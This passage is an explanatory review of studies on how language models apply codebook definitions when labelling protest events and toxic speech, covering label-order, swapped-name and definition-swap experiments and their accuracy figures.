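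CLAS had an advantage in this comparison because it learned thousands of weights for each layer, while the fixed method had a single strength for the whole model. DSAS, another adaptive method, also had one overall strength, and it scored 67.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, little better than the fixed method. Adapting to the context is therefore unlikely to explain all of CLAS's gain.

CLAS also worked surprisingly well with random directions unrelated to the task. On Qwen2.5-7B, these reached 72.4%, more than the 65.1% that the proper directions achieved with a fixed strength. The learned weights must account for much of this performance, so steering a model towards a task with a direction is weak evidence that the model uses that direction to represent the task. When Hsu and colleagues used the directions to detect a concept in a prompt, the proper ones were right 96.1% of the time on average across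 the model's layers, compared with 66.4% for random ones.

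## What counts as a "protest": political codebooks and familiar label names

If a crowd gathers to cheer a new climate law, some protest datasets will include the event and others won't. Researchers build these datasets by having people, called coders, read news reports and give each one a label such as PROTEST, RIOT or RALLY. The coders follow a *codebook*, a document that defines each label and lists exclusions and examples. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) describes two projects that treat supportive crowds differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding events between political actors, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest class.

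The disagreements extend well beyond rallies. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) compared these two codebooks with those of ACE, a research programme on extracting events from text, and ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest.

| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person alone | No, needs "a large number" | No, needs three or more | Yes, implicitly | Yes, no size limit |
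| Violence by protesters | Yes, riots count | No | Yes, as a subclass | Yes |
| In favour of a policy | Not mentioned | No | No, diplomatic cooperation | Under a separate label, RALLY |
| Labour strike | Yes | No, unless with a demonstration | Yes, as a subclass | Not coded, for lack of resources |
| Hunger strike | Not mentioned | No | Yes, as a subclass | Not mentioned |
| Online protest | Probably not | No | Not mentioned | Yes |

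The Consortium's dataset covers protests in a broad sense, but its PROTEST label applies only to crowds that express disapproval. Supportive crowds get the label RALLY. None of the four definitions is more correct than the others, because each project had its own purpose. A researcher studying whether peaceful crowds weaken a government needs to exclude riots, while one studying unrest in general may want to include them.

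### The name alone or the whole codebook

Researchers commonly assume that label names are enough, as when they send a model a news report with the instruction "label this as protest or riot". According to Halterman and Keith, a well-known test of language models on 25 social science datasets largely left the class definitions out of its prompts. Without a definition, the model can rely only on its prior concept of a protest, which can't match all four codebooks.

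The alternative, putting the codebook in the prompt, can also fail because a model may still label documents by the ordinary sense of the label's name. This failure can be easy to miss in an accuracy score. If the ordinary sense and the project's definition give the same label for 90 documents out of 100, a model that ignores the definition can still be right 90% of the time, with all its errors on the cases for which the project wrote its own definition.

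The codebook for BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, gives several familiar labels unusual definitions. It defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that becomes violent, but neither side can be a state force. One of its examples is a mob that beat police officers who had raided a gambling den. Many people would call this a riot, but the correct label is VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION because the police were involved. The label ASSASSINATION applies whenever someone finds a body with bullet wounds, even if the victim was not a public figure.

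### Seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith propose seven tests. Most change the codebook or the document in a controlled way and check whether the model's answers change, or stay the same, as they should.

| Test | What the model must do |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Legal labels | Answer only with labels that are in the codebook |
| 2. Definition recovery | Name the label for a definition copied from the codebook |
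| 3. Codebook examples | Give the right label for examples copied from the codebook |
| 4. Order | Give the same answers when the entries are in a different order |
| 5. Exclusion rule | Apply an added exclusion where it holds and nowhere else |
| 6. Generic labels | Classify correctly when the names are LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on |
| 7. Swapped labels | Classify by definition when the names have changed places |

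The first four tests don't require correct labels for new documents, so a researcher can run them before paying anyone to produce those labels. Tests 1 to 3 are easy because a model can pass them by matching text. Passing them shows that the model can locate information in the codebook, but not that it can apply a definition to a new report.

The exclusion test uses an absurd rule so a model can't pass by relying on associations with riots from its training. Suppose a report describes a riot. Halterman and Keith add a rule to the codebook that excludes any document that "discusses an elephant" from the category, and they add the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the report. Including or omitting each addition gives four combinations of codebook and report.

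| | Original codebook | Codebook with the elephant rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original report | RIOT | RIOT |
| Report with the elephant sentence | RIOT | Any label except RIOT |

A model passes only if it gets all four versions right. A model that ignores the rule will get three right, and so will one that drops RIOT whenever it reads about elephants or whenever the codebook contains the rule. Scoring each answer separately would give each of these shortcuts 75%.

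The rule would be clearer if the category didn't apply to any report containing the word "elephant". As written, a careful reader might keep the label RIOT for a report with one stray sentence about elephants, since such a report hardly "discusses" them.

Halterman and Keith ran the tests on BFRS with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B did well on the first three tests, but OLMo-7B did so badly that they dropped it. All four models' answers depended on the order of the entries. They then gave the last three tests to only Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both did poorly on the elephant rule and got worse when the label names were generic or swapped.

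The generic-label test is fairer than the swapped-label test. With swapped labels, a model might have to write TERRORISM for a riot, and a human coder would probably make mistakes with such a codebook too. Researchers have made similar swaps with definitions of toxicity and with the labels of worked examples. Generic labels contain no familiar words that could mislead the model. If accuracy still drops, that suggests the model had been relying partly on the names, though the drop could also come from the difficulty of matching 12 numbers to 12 definitions.

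### Scores on three codebooks

Halterman and Keith also measured ordinary accuracy on BFRS, on the Crowd Counting Consortium's data and on sentences from party manifestos. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. *Weighted F1* weights each class's score by the size of the class, while *macro-F1* counts every class equally. The "zero-shot" columns show scores with the full codebook in the prompt. The last column shows Mistral-7B after *fine-tuning*, or further training on documents labelled by people.

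| Data | Labels | Always the commonest label | Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | Mistral-7B, zero-shot | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence in Pakistan (BFRS) | 12 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| US protests (Consortium) | 8 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

These scores are out of date. The paper appeared in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024, and Halterman and Keith expected newer ones to overtake them quickly. The kinds of error they found are more useful than the scores.

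The best zero-shot score, 0.65 on US protests, depends heavily on the most common class. Mistral-7B scored 0.78 on PROTEST, which covered 647 of the 1,009 reports, but 0.32 on MARCH and 0.04 on DEMONSTRATION. Its macro-F1 was only 0.32. The codebook reserves DEMONSTRATION for a small class of 17 reports, and the model found about three of them. Given its precision (the share of its DEMONSTRATION answers that were right), it must have used the label well over 100 times. In ordinary English almost any protest is a demonstration, so the model may have used the everyday sense of the word.

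The results on BFRS fit this explanation only partly. Mistral-7B did best on DRONE_ASSASSINATION (0.97), whose name describes the class almost completely, and it missed nearly half of the cases under the codebook's unusually broad ASSASSINATION label. But it also missed 99% of government attacks on non-state combatants, although that label's name describes the class quite well, so a familiar name is clearly not the only source of error.

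Halterman and Keith read samples of Mistral-7B's answers and found some that violated the codebook. For a manifesto sentence about financial support for poor students, the model answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE", although the entry for the welfare label explicitly excludes education. It labelled a report RALLY when the right label was DEMONSTRATION, apparently because the first sentence contained the word "rally". It also invented a label for a promise to give new spouses permanent residency.

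They also removed parts of the BFRS codebook to see which ones mattered. Most removals lowered Mistral-7B's score. But when only the label names and definitions were left, removing the definitions unexpectedly raised the score. The short definitions may have added little to names like GOV_ATTACK_ON_CIVILIANS, which are already almost definitions.

Fine-tuning helped most on BFRS, where training on 20,978 documents raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.53 to 0.82. These documents were short summaries written by the project's coders, which made the task easier than working from news articles. On US protests, which had fewer and much longer articles, the gain was 0.07.

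Halterman and Keith tested fine-tuned models on codebooks that were not in the training data. The models did poorly, even after training on more than one codebook. Although every training prompt included the codebook, the models had apparently learned what the labels meant in those projects, not how to apply a new definition. This may be good enough for a project that will never change its codebook, but a researcher who revises the definition of RIOT halfway through would probably have to train the model again.

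### A hunger strike announced, held and ended

A label can also depend on whether an event has happened yet. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studies this with PLOVER, a scheme based on CAMEO. The model reads a sentence with two marked actors and has to say what the first did to the second. In one example, the first actor is Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist, and the second is the Algerian security forces.

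| What the text reports | Label | Broad group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sidhoum announced that he would begin a hunger strike | THREATEN | Conflict, in words |
| Sidhoum staged a hunger strike | PROTEST | Conflict, in deeds |
| Sidhoum ended his hunger strike after negotiations | YIELD | Cooperation, in deeds |

All three texts are about a hunger strike, so a model that matches words to labels would probably answer PROTEST each time. He and colleagues wrote the first and third to illustrate the rule, while the second is a shortened version of a real news report. Even the second would not count as a protest in ACLED, which excludes hunger strikes by individuals.

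He and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,033 examples with 15 labels, using three prompts with increasing guidance. The first prompt contained only the label names. The second added short definitions and sorted the labels into four broad groups. The third added worked examples and rules for difficult cases, such as treating promised aid as AGREE and delivered aid as AID, or counting peacekeepers sent to help as AID rather than MOBILIZE.

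| Macro-F1, average of four models | Names only | Short definitions | Full codebook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 classes (cooperation or conflict) | 0.893 | | 0.914 |
| 4 classes (words or deeds) | 0.597 | | 0.808 |
| 15 labels | 0.457 | 0.574 | 0.633 |

The label names alone were nearly enough to tell conflict from cooperation. They were much less useful for telling a threat from a protest, or a promise from a delivery, and the codebook helped most with these distinctions. With the 15 labels, all four models improved at each step, though Qwen2.5's improvement at the last step was small enough to be due to chance.

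This seems to conflict with the BFRS experiment, where removing the definitions raised the score. Both studies tested a version of Mistral-7B, and here its score rose from 0.409 to 0.555 with the short definitions. One possible reason is that PLOVER's names are single words such as YIELD and CONSULT, which are much less informative than the long names in BFRS. The short-definition prompt also included the four groups and a rule for choosing between conflict in words and conflict in deeds, so the definitions may not account for the whole increase.

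An older system still did better than any of these prompts, reaching 0.824. It turns the codebook into statements such as "the source threatened the target", scores how well each one follows from the text, and then uses a hand-built decision tree to decide whether the event has happened. The tree works in a fixed order and always checks timing, while a language model with the same rules in its prompt may not use them.

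Telling the models to reason step by step did not close the gap. Adding this instruction to the full codebook lowered macro-F1 from 0.633 to 0.477, with a drop in all four models. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that chain of thought helps mainly with maths and symbolic problems. But on a smaller set of 312 examples, the step-by-step prompt had the highest accuracy of any method, 0.642 compared with 0.619 for the full codebook alone. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different texts and accuracy gives more weight to common labels than macro-F1 does. They do make it hard to say whether the instruction hurts in general or mostly on rare labels.

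### New order, new names and exchanged names

He and colleagues then kept the 312 texts fixed and reversed the order of the codebook's entries, leaving every definition the same. This changed 21.2% of the predictions. The models always output their most likely next word, so these changes are unlikely to be random variation between runs. Accuracy hardly changed, from 0.619 to 0.625.

A little arithmetic shows how both can be true. Call the share of answers that went from wrong to right *gained*, from right to wrong *lost*, and from one wrong label to another *moved*:

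gained + lost + moved = 0.212

gained − lost = 0.006

At most, 10.9% of all answers went from wrong to right and 10.3% went from right to wrong, if none moved from one wrong label to another. A researcher who checked only the accuracy score would see no problem. But if the changed answers were mostly about one country or year, the order of the codebook could create or hide a trend in the data.

The full codebook was a little more stable than the short definitions, for which reversing the order changed 25.5% of predictions. But it did no better in He and colleagues' generic-label and swapped-label tests. Their swapped codebook gave the definition of PROTEST the name MOBILIZE, so a model that followed the codebook should answer MOBILIZE for Sidhoum's hunger strike.

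| Prompt | Accuracy, original codebook | Weighted F1, generic labels | Weighted F1, swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Full codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Full codebook, step by step | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Only the entries that fit the text | 0.633 | 0.522 | 0.191 |
| One worked example per label, no definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

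Accuracy and weighted F1 are different measures, so the first column is only a rough baseline for the other two. Still, the models given definitions kept most of their performance under generic labels. They must have been using the definitions or examples in the codebook, because the name "LABEL_7" gives no information about threats or protests. As expected, the prompt without definitions did far worse.

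The swapped-label scores look like strong evidence that familiar names override definitions. A model guessing at random among the 15 labels would be right about 7% of the time, and the model given the full codebook scored 0.081. In one case, the model answered THREATEN for a text about North Korea threatening to shell a Christmas tree, even though the codebook listed the definition of a threat under the name AID.

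However, He and colleagues warn that these scores don't isolate the effect of familiar label names. They changed the name at the top of each codebook entry but left the original names in the general instruction and in some definitions. The general instruction still classified a protest made in order to request something as PROTEST, for example, and still gave original label names as sample answers. A model that answered PROTEST for the hunger strike therefore violated the new codebook entry but followed the instruction above it. The low scores may partly reflect which of these conflicting directions the models followed.

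The generic-label prompts had a milder version of the same fault, because some rules referred to names that were no longer on the list. This could explain why the full codebook did worse than the short definitions in both tests, since it has more rules that mention a label by its old name. The BFRS codebook also refers to labels by name in many places, such as a note that a clash with police "would be a Violent Political Demonstration", so the tests by Halterman and Keith may have the same problem.

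The order test doesn't have this weakness, since reversing the entries creates no contradictions. It is the best evidence in the study that the models were not simply applying definitions. But it doesn't measure the effect of familiar names, because those stayed the same. A cleaner naming test would replace each label everywhere in the prompt, including the rules and sample answers. He and colleagues also didn't give the altered codebooks to human coders, so it's unclear how much worse the models were than people would have been. They note that larger models may behave differently.

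### The same scheme on a second dataset

He and colleagues also applied PLOVER to 802 texts from two other collections, ACE and WikiEvents. On these texts, the average macro-F1 rose from 0.757 with label names only to 0.782 with short definitions and 0.794 with the full codebook.

This test had only two classes, cooperation and conflict. The two collections used their own event types, and the PLOVER researchers had to translate seven of these into PLOVER's labels. The translation is only approximate. As the comparison of codebooks showed, ACE counts riots and strikes as demonstrations and requires a large crowd, so its "demonstrate" type doesn't cover the same events as PLOVER's PROTEST. If a model gave a text a different PLOVER label from the translated one, nobody could tell whether the model or the translation was wrong. The broad classes are still usable because nearly all versions of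 a protest are at least a form of conflict.

The gain of 0.037 on the second dataset isn't directly comparable to the 0.176 on the first, because it is for two classes rather than 15. With two classes, the gain on the first dataset was only 0.021, so there is no sign that the codebook helps less on unfamiliar texts. The results on the second dataset also can't show that the rules about promises, threats and deliveries work there, because those rules rarely affect the answer when there are only two classes.

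Even with only two classes, the models' predictions depended on the order of the codebook entries. Swapping the two entries in the full codebook changed 13.6% of the predictions on a subset of 253 texts.

### Errors that a better model does not fix

All of these tests rely on the codebook matching what the researcher means. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith separate two kinds of mistake. An *error of scoring* occurs when the codebook determines the right label but the coder, human or model, chooses another. An *error of definition* (their term is "conceptualization error") occurs when the codebook leaves the case open, so even a coder who follows it perfectly may give a label the researcher didn't want. If a researcher wants to exclude riots but never writes this down, a coder who labels a riot PROTEST has followed the codebook correctly.

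They mainly argue that better models reduce only errors of scoring, and also that language models make errors of definition more likely. Human coders who meet a doubtful case ask whether strikes count, or how many people make a protest, so the researcher has to decide. A model usually just returns a label. This problem is worse when the prompt asks for the label "with no other text", as the prompts in *Codebook LLMs* did.

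Statistical corrections don't help either. Suppose that a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 articles report a protest. One method has a model label all of them and an expert label a random sample, and then subtracts the model's average error:

corrected share = model's share in all articles − (model's share in the sample − expert's share in the sample)

In a hypothetical example, the model finds protests in 30% of all articles. In the sample, it finds them in 31% and the expert finds them in 26%, so the corrected share is 30 − (31 − 26) = 25%. This correction works if the model made scoring errors and the expert made none. But suppose that 4% of the articles are about riots, which the researcher meant to exclude, and the codebook doesn't mention violence. The model and the expert both count these articles as protests, so the difference between their shares stays the same, and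 the method returns 25% when the share the researcher meant to measure is 21%.

Halterman and Keith simulated a similar problem, in which a researcher estimates how protests affect some outcome, such as votes against the government. They gave peaceful protests an effect of +1 and violent events an effect of −5. If a codebook's definition of "protest" covers one violent event for every nine peaceful ones, the average effect of a "protest" is (9 × 1 − 5) / 10 = 0.4, less than half the true value for peaceful protests. As they lowered the rate of labelling errors in steps from 20% to zero, the estimates became more precise whether or not the codebook was complete. They stayed centred on the true effect with a complete codebook but remained wrong with one that didn't mention violence.

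The simulation contains no language model or text, and its result follows from its setup. If the extra events had the same effect as the intended ones, including them would have left the estimated effect unchanged, although the count of protests would still have been too high. The simulation shows that any harm from incomplete codebooks doesn't shrink as the model improves, but not how large that harm is in real studies.

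A capable model could often guess a missing rule from other information in the prompt. If the prompt explained that the study was about peaceful crowds, for example, the model might leave out riots without being told to, because the researcher had supplied the missing information in another form. Without any such hint, the model cannot know which of the four codebooks in the first table the researcher has in mind, however capable it is.

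A more promising use of better models would be to ask them to list the cases that the codebook doesn't settle before they label anything. Halterman and Keith mention several attempts to do this, but they caution that it's an open question whether researchers would then trust their codebooks too much.

Real codebooks have gaps. Two researchers checked 50 of Mistral-7B's labels for US protests and disagreed with the Consortium's own label in 10% of cases. They also found that the Consortium's codebook doesn't say how to label a march that takes place near its target, which fits both MARCH and PROTEST. The Consortium's coders seem to choose MARCH, so a model that answers PROTEST is marked wrong even though the written definition allows it.

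## "Toxic" under six definitions: when the user's meaning meets the model's own

Datasets of abusive language use the same few labels for different things, much as protest datasets do. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) defines toxic speech as text with vulgar or profane language, whether or not it is abusive. Perspective, a tool from Google and Jigsaw that scores online comments, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. "That was a bloody brilliant goal" is toxic by the first definition and probably not by the second. "Someone of your limited intelligence should leave this to the rest of us" is probably toxic by the second definition but not by the first.

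Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the classes of six English datasets by averaging numerical representations of the words in their messages. The hate speech classes of two Twitter datasets were close. But "toxic" in a set of Wikipedia comments was not close to "aggression" in a set of Facebook messages, although both labels were meant as general terms for abuse. Perspective's F1 score for hate speech also varied widely across the datasets. They concluded that most public datasets in the field are incompatible.

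Researchers who merge such datasets have to disregard these differences. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combined sixteen of them under the labels Hate and Neutral, which meant counting merely offensive posts as hate. It warns that this simplification may distort comparisons between datasets.

A language model can in principle avoid the problem, because a user can give it a different definition for each dataset. But the model also has a prior concept of "toxic". In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested whether the user's definition or this prior concept determines the model's labels. They had nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral, label 1,000 texts from each of five main datasets. The models answered yes or no and stated their confidence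 from 0 to 100. The newest model dates from early 2025, and the prompts didn't ask for reasoning, so the scores may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

The table summarises the six definitions in the study. The last two columns apply them to invented messages.

| Definition | What counts | "Damn, I lost again" | "You're useless, delete the game" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter Hate (narrow) | Hatred or insults aimed at a group because of race, religion, gender and so on | No | No |
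| Fox News comments (narrow) | Threatening or demeaning people because of their identity | No | No |
| GameTox (medium) | Hate, threats, extremism, insults and anything else that spoils the game | Probably not | Yes |
| OLID (medium) | Insults, threats and any swearing | Yes | Yes |
| CONDA (broad) | Swearing, attacks, sarcasm and veiled insults, except undirected frustration | No | Yes |
| Jigsaw (broad) | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that drive people away | Probably not | Yes |

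The first five datasets in the study's list match all of these definitions except CONDA's. CONDA, a gaming dataset, supplied a definition but no texts. "Narrow", "medium" and "broad" are Casanova and colleagues' own terms, and they are rough, since OLID's medium definition covers the first message while CONDA's broad one explicitly excludes it.

### Comparing a model's own account with a definition

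To find out what a model already understood by a label, Casanova and colleagues gave it the label's name and asked it to describe in its own words what content qualifies. They then used a *sentence encoder*, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The match between the model's account and the dataset's definition is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

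match = cos(angle between the model's account and the definition)

A match of 1 means the same direction, and a match near 0 means the texts have little in common. Casanova and colleagues averaged the results of six encoders and called the average *Definition-Specific Familiarity*. They calculated it for nine models and six datasets (the main five and a second Jigsaw dataset), which gives 54 model-dataset pairs.

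Across these pairs, the correlation between match and accuracy was +0.74, but much of that comes from differences between datasets. Twitter Hate had an average match of 0.80 and 90% accuracy without a definition, while Jigsaw had an average match of 0.46 and 71% accuracy. Jigsaw's texts may be harder to label. Its definition is also a single sentence, which could lower its similarity to a model's long account.

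A *partial correlation* removes such differences. In effect, it subtracts each dataset's average from the match and from the accuracy, then correlates what is left. This correlation was +0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.62, so on a given dataset, models whose accounts were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate. The match accounts for about 17% (0.41 squared) of the variation in accuracy that remains within datasets. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the better-matched of two models would be the more accurate one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

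The correlation doesn't show that a better match causes higher accuracy. Differences between models remain after subtracting the dataset averages, and a more capable model may both write a fuller account of hate speech and label texts better. Subtracting each model's average as well would help rule this out. The 54 pairs also come from only nine models, so they provide less evidence than 54 independent pairs would.

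The partial correlation was +0.53 even when the prompt contained the definition and four examples, so that the model no longer had to rely on its own definition. The model's prior concept may still influence how it reads the definition in the prompt, or the match may partly measure general ability.

Casanova and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that models do well on texts they remember from training. They gave each model the first 40% of a text and measured how closely its continuation resembled the original. Within datasets, models that reproduced more of the texts were no more accurate, and the three partial correlations were slightly negative.

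### Errors fixed and correct answers broken

Adding a definition to a prompt can correct some answers and spoil others. Casanova and colleagues measure these separately:

rescue rate = wrong answers that the new prompt corrects / all answers that were wrong before

corruption rate = right answers that the new prompt spoils / all answers that were right before

Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts and gets 200 wrong. A new prompt corrects 35% of the wrong answers, or 70, but spoils 6% of the 800 correct ones, or 48. The net gain is 22 texts, which raises accuracy from 80% to 82.2%. Because this model starts with four right answers for every wrong one, a new prompt helps only if the percentage of wrong answers it corrects is more than four times the percentage of right answers it spoils.

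The actual rescue rate over all models and prompts was 34.8%, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for the much smaller Mistral-Small-24B. These rates include prompts with definitions taken from the wrong datasets, so they aren't a clean measure of what a good prompt can do.

Some arithmetic gives an estimate for the right definition alone. Adding it changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With yes-or-no labels, every change either corrects an error or spoils a correct answer:

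corrected + spoiled = 11.3

corrected − spoiled = 1.7

So it corrected 6.5% of all answers and spoiled 4.8%. This gives a rescue rate of 6.5 / 19.7 = 33% and a corruption rate of 4.8 / 80.3 = 6%. Including wrong definitions therefore doesn't explain why the pooled rate is so low.

Models were least likely to correct errors they had made with high confidence. The rescue rate was 51.8% for errors with a stated confidence between 60 and 70, and 20.8% for those above 90. It was also low for the few errors with very low confidence. Many of these were single words from game chats, such as "noob" or "bot", which are hard to judge without the surrounding conversation.

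Casanova and colleagues call the persistence of confident errors *decision stickiness*. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the dataset. If a human annotator overlooked an obvious insult, a model that flags it will be confident and will be counted as wrong, but it should not change its answer when given the definition. Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on the second Jigsaw dataset, whose makers tried to reduce bias in labels about identity groups, and found rescue rates between 24.9% and 38.2%. The repeated analysis addresses that bias but not careless labelling. Asking experts to relabel a sample of the confident errors would show how many were model errors.

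Further attempts to correct a model's errors in the same conversation worked surprisingly badly. For six of the models, Casanova and colleagues took 100 errors per dataset and tried to correct them in three turns. They first added labelled examples, then the right definition, and finally a request to reconsider. Each turn included the model's previous answers and confidence scores.

| Errors corrected so far | After examples | After the definition | After a request to reconsider |
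| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All errors | 7.5% | 16.3% | 18.7% |
| Errors with confidence above 90 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 8.5% |

Even after three turns, the rate was only about half as high as with a single fresh prompt. Seeing its own earlier answer may have made the model more likely to repeat it, though the two tests also used different samples of errors. If the earlier answer is the reason, a user who wants to correct a label would do better to put the definition in a new conversation than to argue in the old one. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is unreliable because refusals removed 78.8% of its sampled items.

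Choosing the examples automatically didn't help much either. With DSPy, a tool that picks examples to maximise accuracy on a small labelled set, the average was 80.2%, or 81.5% when the prompt also included the right definition.

Prompting has a larger effect on some other yes-or-no tasks. On two datasets about irony and subjective statements, four examples raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 78.8%, and definitions raised it to 68.5%. Models had more room to improve on these tasks, and an example of an ironic tweet may convey more than a sentence about incongruence.

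### Definitions taken from another dataset

Casanova and colleagues next gave the models definitions from other datasets. For example, a model might label Jigsaw's forum comments using the definition from Twitter Hate. The model was then told to label something different from what the dataset's annotators were supposed to label, whereas in the swapped-label test for political codebooks, a model had to use an unfamiliar name for a class.

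| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Labels changed | Shift in share flagged | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 11.3% | reference | 88.1% |
| Twitter Hate | 78.5% | 23.1% | −12.1 points | 88.1% |
| Fox News | 82.6% | 17.5% | −7.2 points | 90.6% |
| GameTox | 79.6% | 15.4% | +0.5 points | 86.5% |
| OLID | 81.9% | 10.9% | +5.1 points | 89.1% |
| Jigsaw | 81.1% | 9.2% | +8.8 points | 85.0% |
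| CONDA | 76.4% | 13.3% | +13.1 points | 88.5% |

The models used the definitions they were given. They flagged fewer texts as toxic under narrow definitions and more under broad ones, and the highest and lowest shares of flagged texts were 25 percentage points apart. If the models had relied only on their prior concepts of toxicity, the share flagged would hardly have changed.

This can be consistent with the stubborn errors, because a definition can change how much a model flags without greatly improving how it ranks texts by toxicity. Casanova and colleagues also report the *AUC*, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Adding the right definition raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, but the average AUC went from 0.868 to 0.864, and no model's AUC rose by more than 0.011. So the definition probably helped mainly by moving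 the cut-off for flagging a text. The definition from Twitter Hate must have changed the ranking as well, since it lowered the AUC considerably in six models, to an average of 0.790.

Mistral-Small-24B shows the risk of being easy to steer. With the Twitter Hate definition, it corrected 73.7% of its earlier errors but changed 21.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The model was right on 78% of texts over all five datasets, and at that accuracy the two effects would almost cancel out.

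Users couldn't detect a wrong definition from the models' stated confidence. It averaged between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong definitions, compared with 87.0% with no definition, and was highest with the narrow one from Fox News. Casanova and colleagues call this a failure of calibration, which is partly fair because average confidence exceeded average accuracy with every definition. But a model asked whether "you're useless" attacks someone's identity can answer no with high confidence, and it has no information that the user wanted to catch ordinary insults too. As Casanova and colleagues also note, the confidence is about the label given the instructions, so someone who sends only low-confidence texts to human reviewers won't find out that the definition is wrong. The same probably applies to moderation models that read a policy before labelling.

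### Why a wrong definition can score as well as the right one

The Fox News definition averaged 82.6% on other datasets, slightly above the 82.0% average for datasets paired with their own definitions. This doesn't show that its wording is better, because the two averages cover different texts. The 82.0% includes all five datasets, while the 82.6% leaves out the Fox News comments, since the definition would be the right one there.

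Fox News was one of the harder datasets. With no definition, the six models in the main analysis averaged 79.6% on all five datasets and 81.5% on the four other than Fox News. With the Fox News definition, they averaged about 81.8% on those four, which is barely higher. Leaving out Fox News might raise the average for the datasets' own definitions by less, because those definitions helped especially on Fox News comments. A fair comparison between the Fox News definition and the datasets' own definitions would use the same four datasets for both.

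Some wrong definitions were also closer to the right one than others. The definitions from Fox News and Twitter Hate both require an attack on identity, so swapping them changes little. The score on the Twitter Hate texts was 88.7% with the Fox News definition, compared with 80.8% with CONDA's, which also covers sarcasm and personal attacks.

Narrow definitions may have another advantage on datasets with few positive cases. Only 5.8% of the original Twitter Hate dataset is hate speech. In a sample with that proportion, a model that never flagged anything would be right 94.2% of the time, so a definition that discourages flagging can raise accuracy without helping the model recognise hate speech.

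Casanova and colleagues suggest two more explanations. The Fox News definition may be clearer, or closer to the models' own concept. Or the annotators may have applied a different standard from their dataset's official definition. Fortuna and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch in the Jigsaw data, where the instructions treat insults and obscenity as kinds of toxicity. Annotators marked 301 comments as insults and 317 as obscene without marking them as toxic. A model that followed the definition would be scored as wrong on those comments.

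An earlier study, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025), suggests that official definitions often fail to help. The researchers collected 20 definitions and broke them into 14 elements, such as the target, the possible consequences and the mention of implicit hate. They then built new definitions by adding and removing elements, keeping the wording of each element fixed. They tested three fairly small models on three datasets, using these new definitions, each dataset's own definition and a prompt with no definition.

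In five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, including the dataset's own definition in the prompt led to a lower macro-F1 score than including no definition. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences built to cover particular kinds of hate, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 84.8 to 76.7. The dataset's own definition also never scored best, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each combination was tested with 17 other definitions and a few of those could have scored higher by luck.

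Llama's drop may be due to HateCheck being in its training data, as Melis and colleagues suspect. If so, Llama could recall the labels from training when the prompt had no definition, and adding a definition interfered with that recall.

The elements had fairly specific effects. In Mistral-7B, adding a sentence that exempts attacks on someone's personality or opinions cut errors on harmless sentences that look hateful from 34.8% to 23.3%. But errors on hateful sentences with altered spelling rose from 20.8% to 29.2%, apparently because the model became less likely to flag any sentence, as the models in the later study did with narrow definitions. Some errors persisted almost regardless of the definition. Llama-3-8B misjudged 93.75% of sentences that quote a hateful remark in order to condemn it.

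### Whether the definition matters more than the model

Casanova and colleagues argue that careful definitions matter more than choosing a larger or more capable model. They base this on a 17-point range in accuracy between definitions, compared with about 5 points between models on average. But the first figure comes from one dataset, and the second is averaged over all of them. The table shows the range between wrong definitions within each dataset.

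| Dataset | Worst wrong definition | Best wrong definition | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | 61.6% (CONDA) | 78.4% (Twitter Hate) | 16.8 points |
| Twitter Hate | 80.8% (CONDA) | 89.1% (GameTox) | 8.3 points |
| Jigsaw | 70.4% (CONDA) | 77.4% (OLID) | 7.0 points |
| GameTox | 85.0% (Twitter Hate) | 90.9% (OLID) | 5.9 points |
| OLID | 74.3% (Twitter Hate) | 79.9% (Jigsaw) | 5.6 points |

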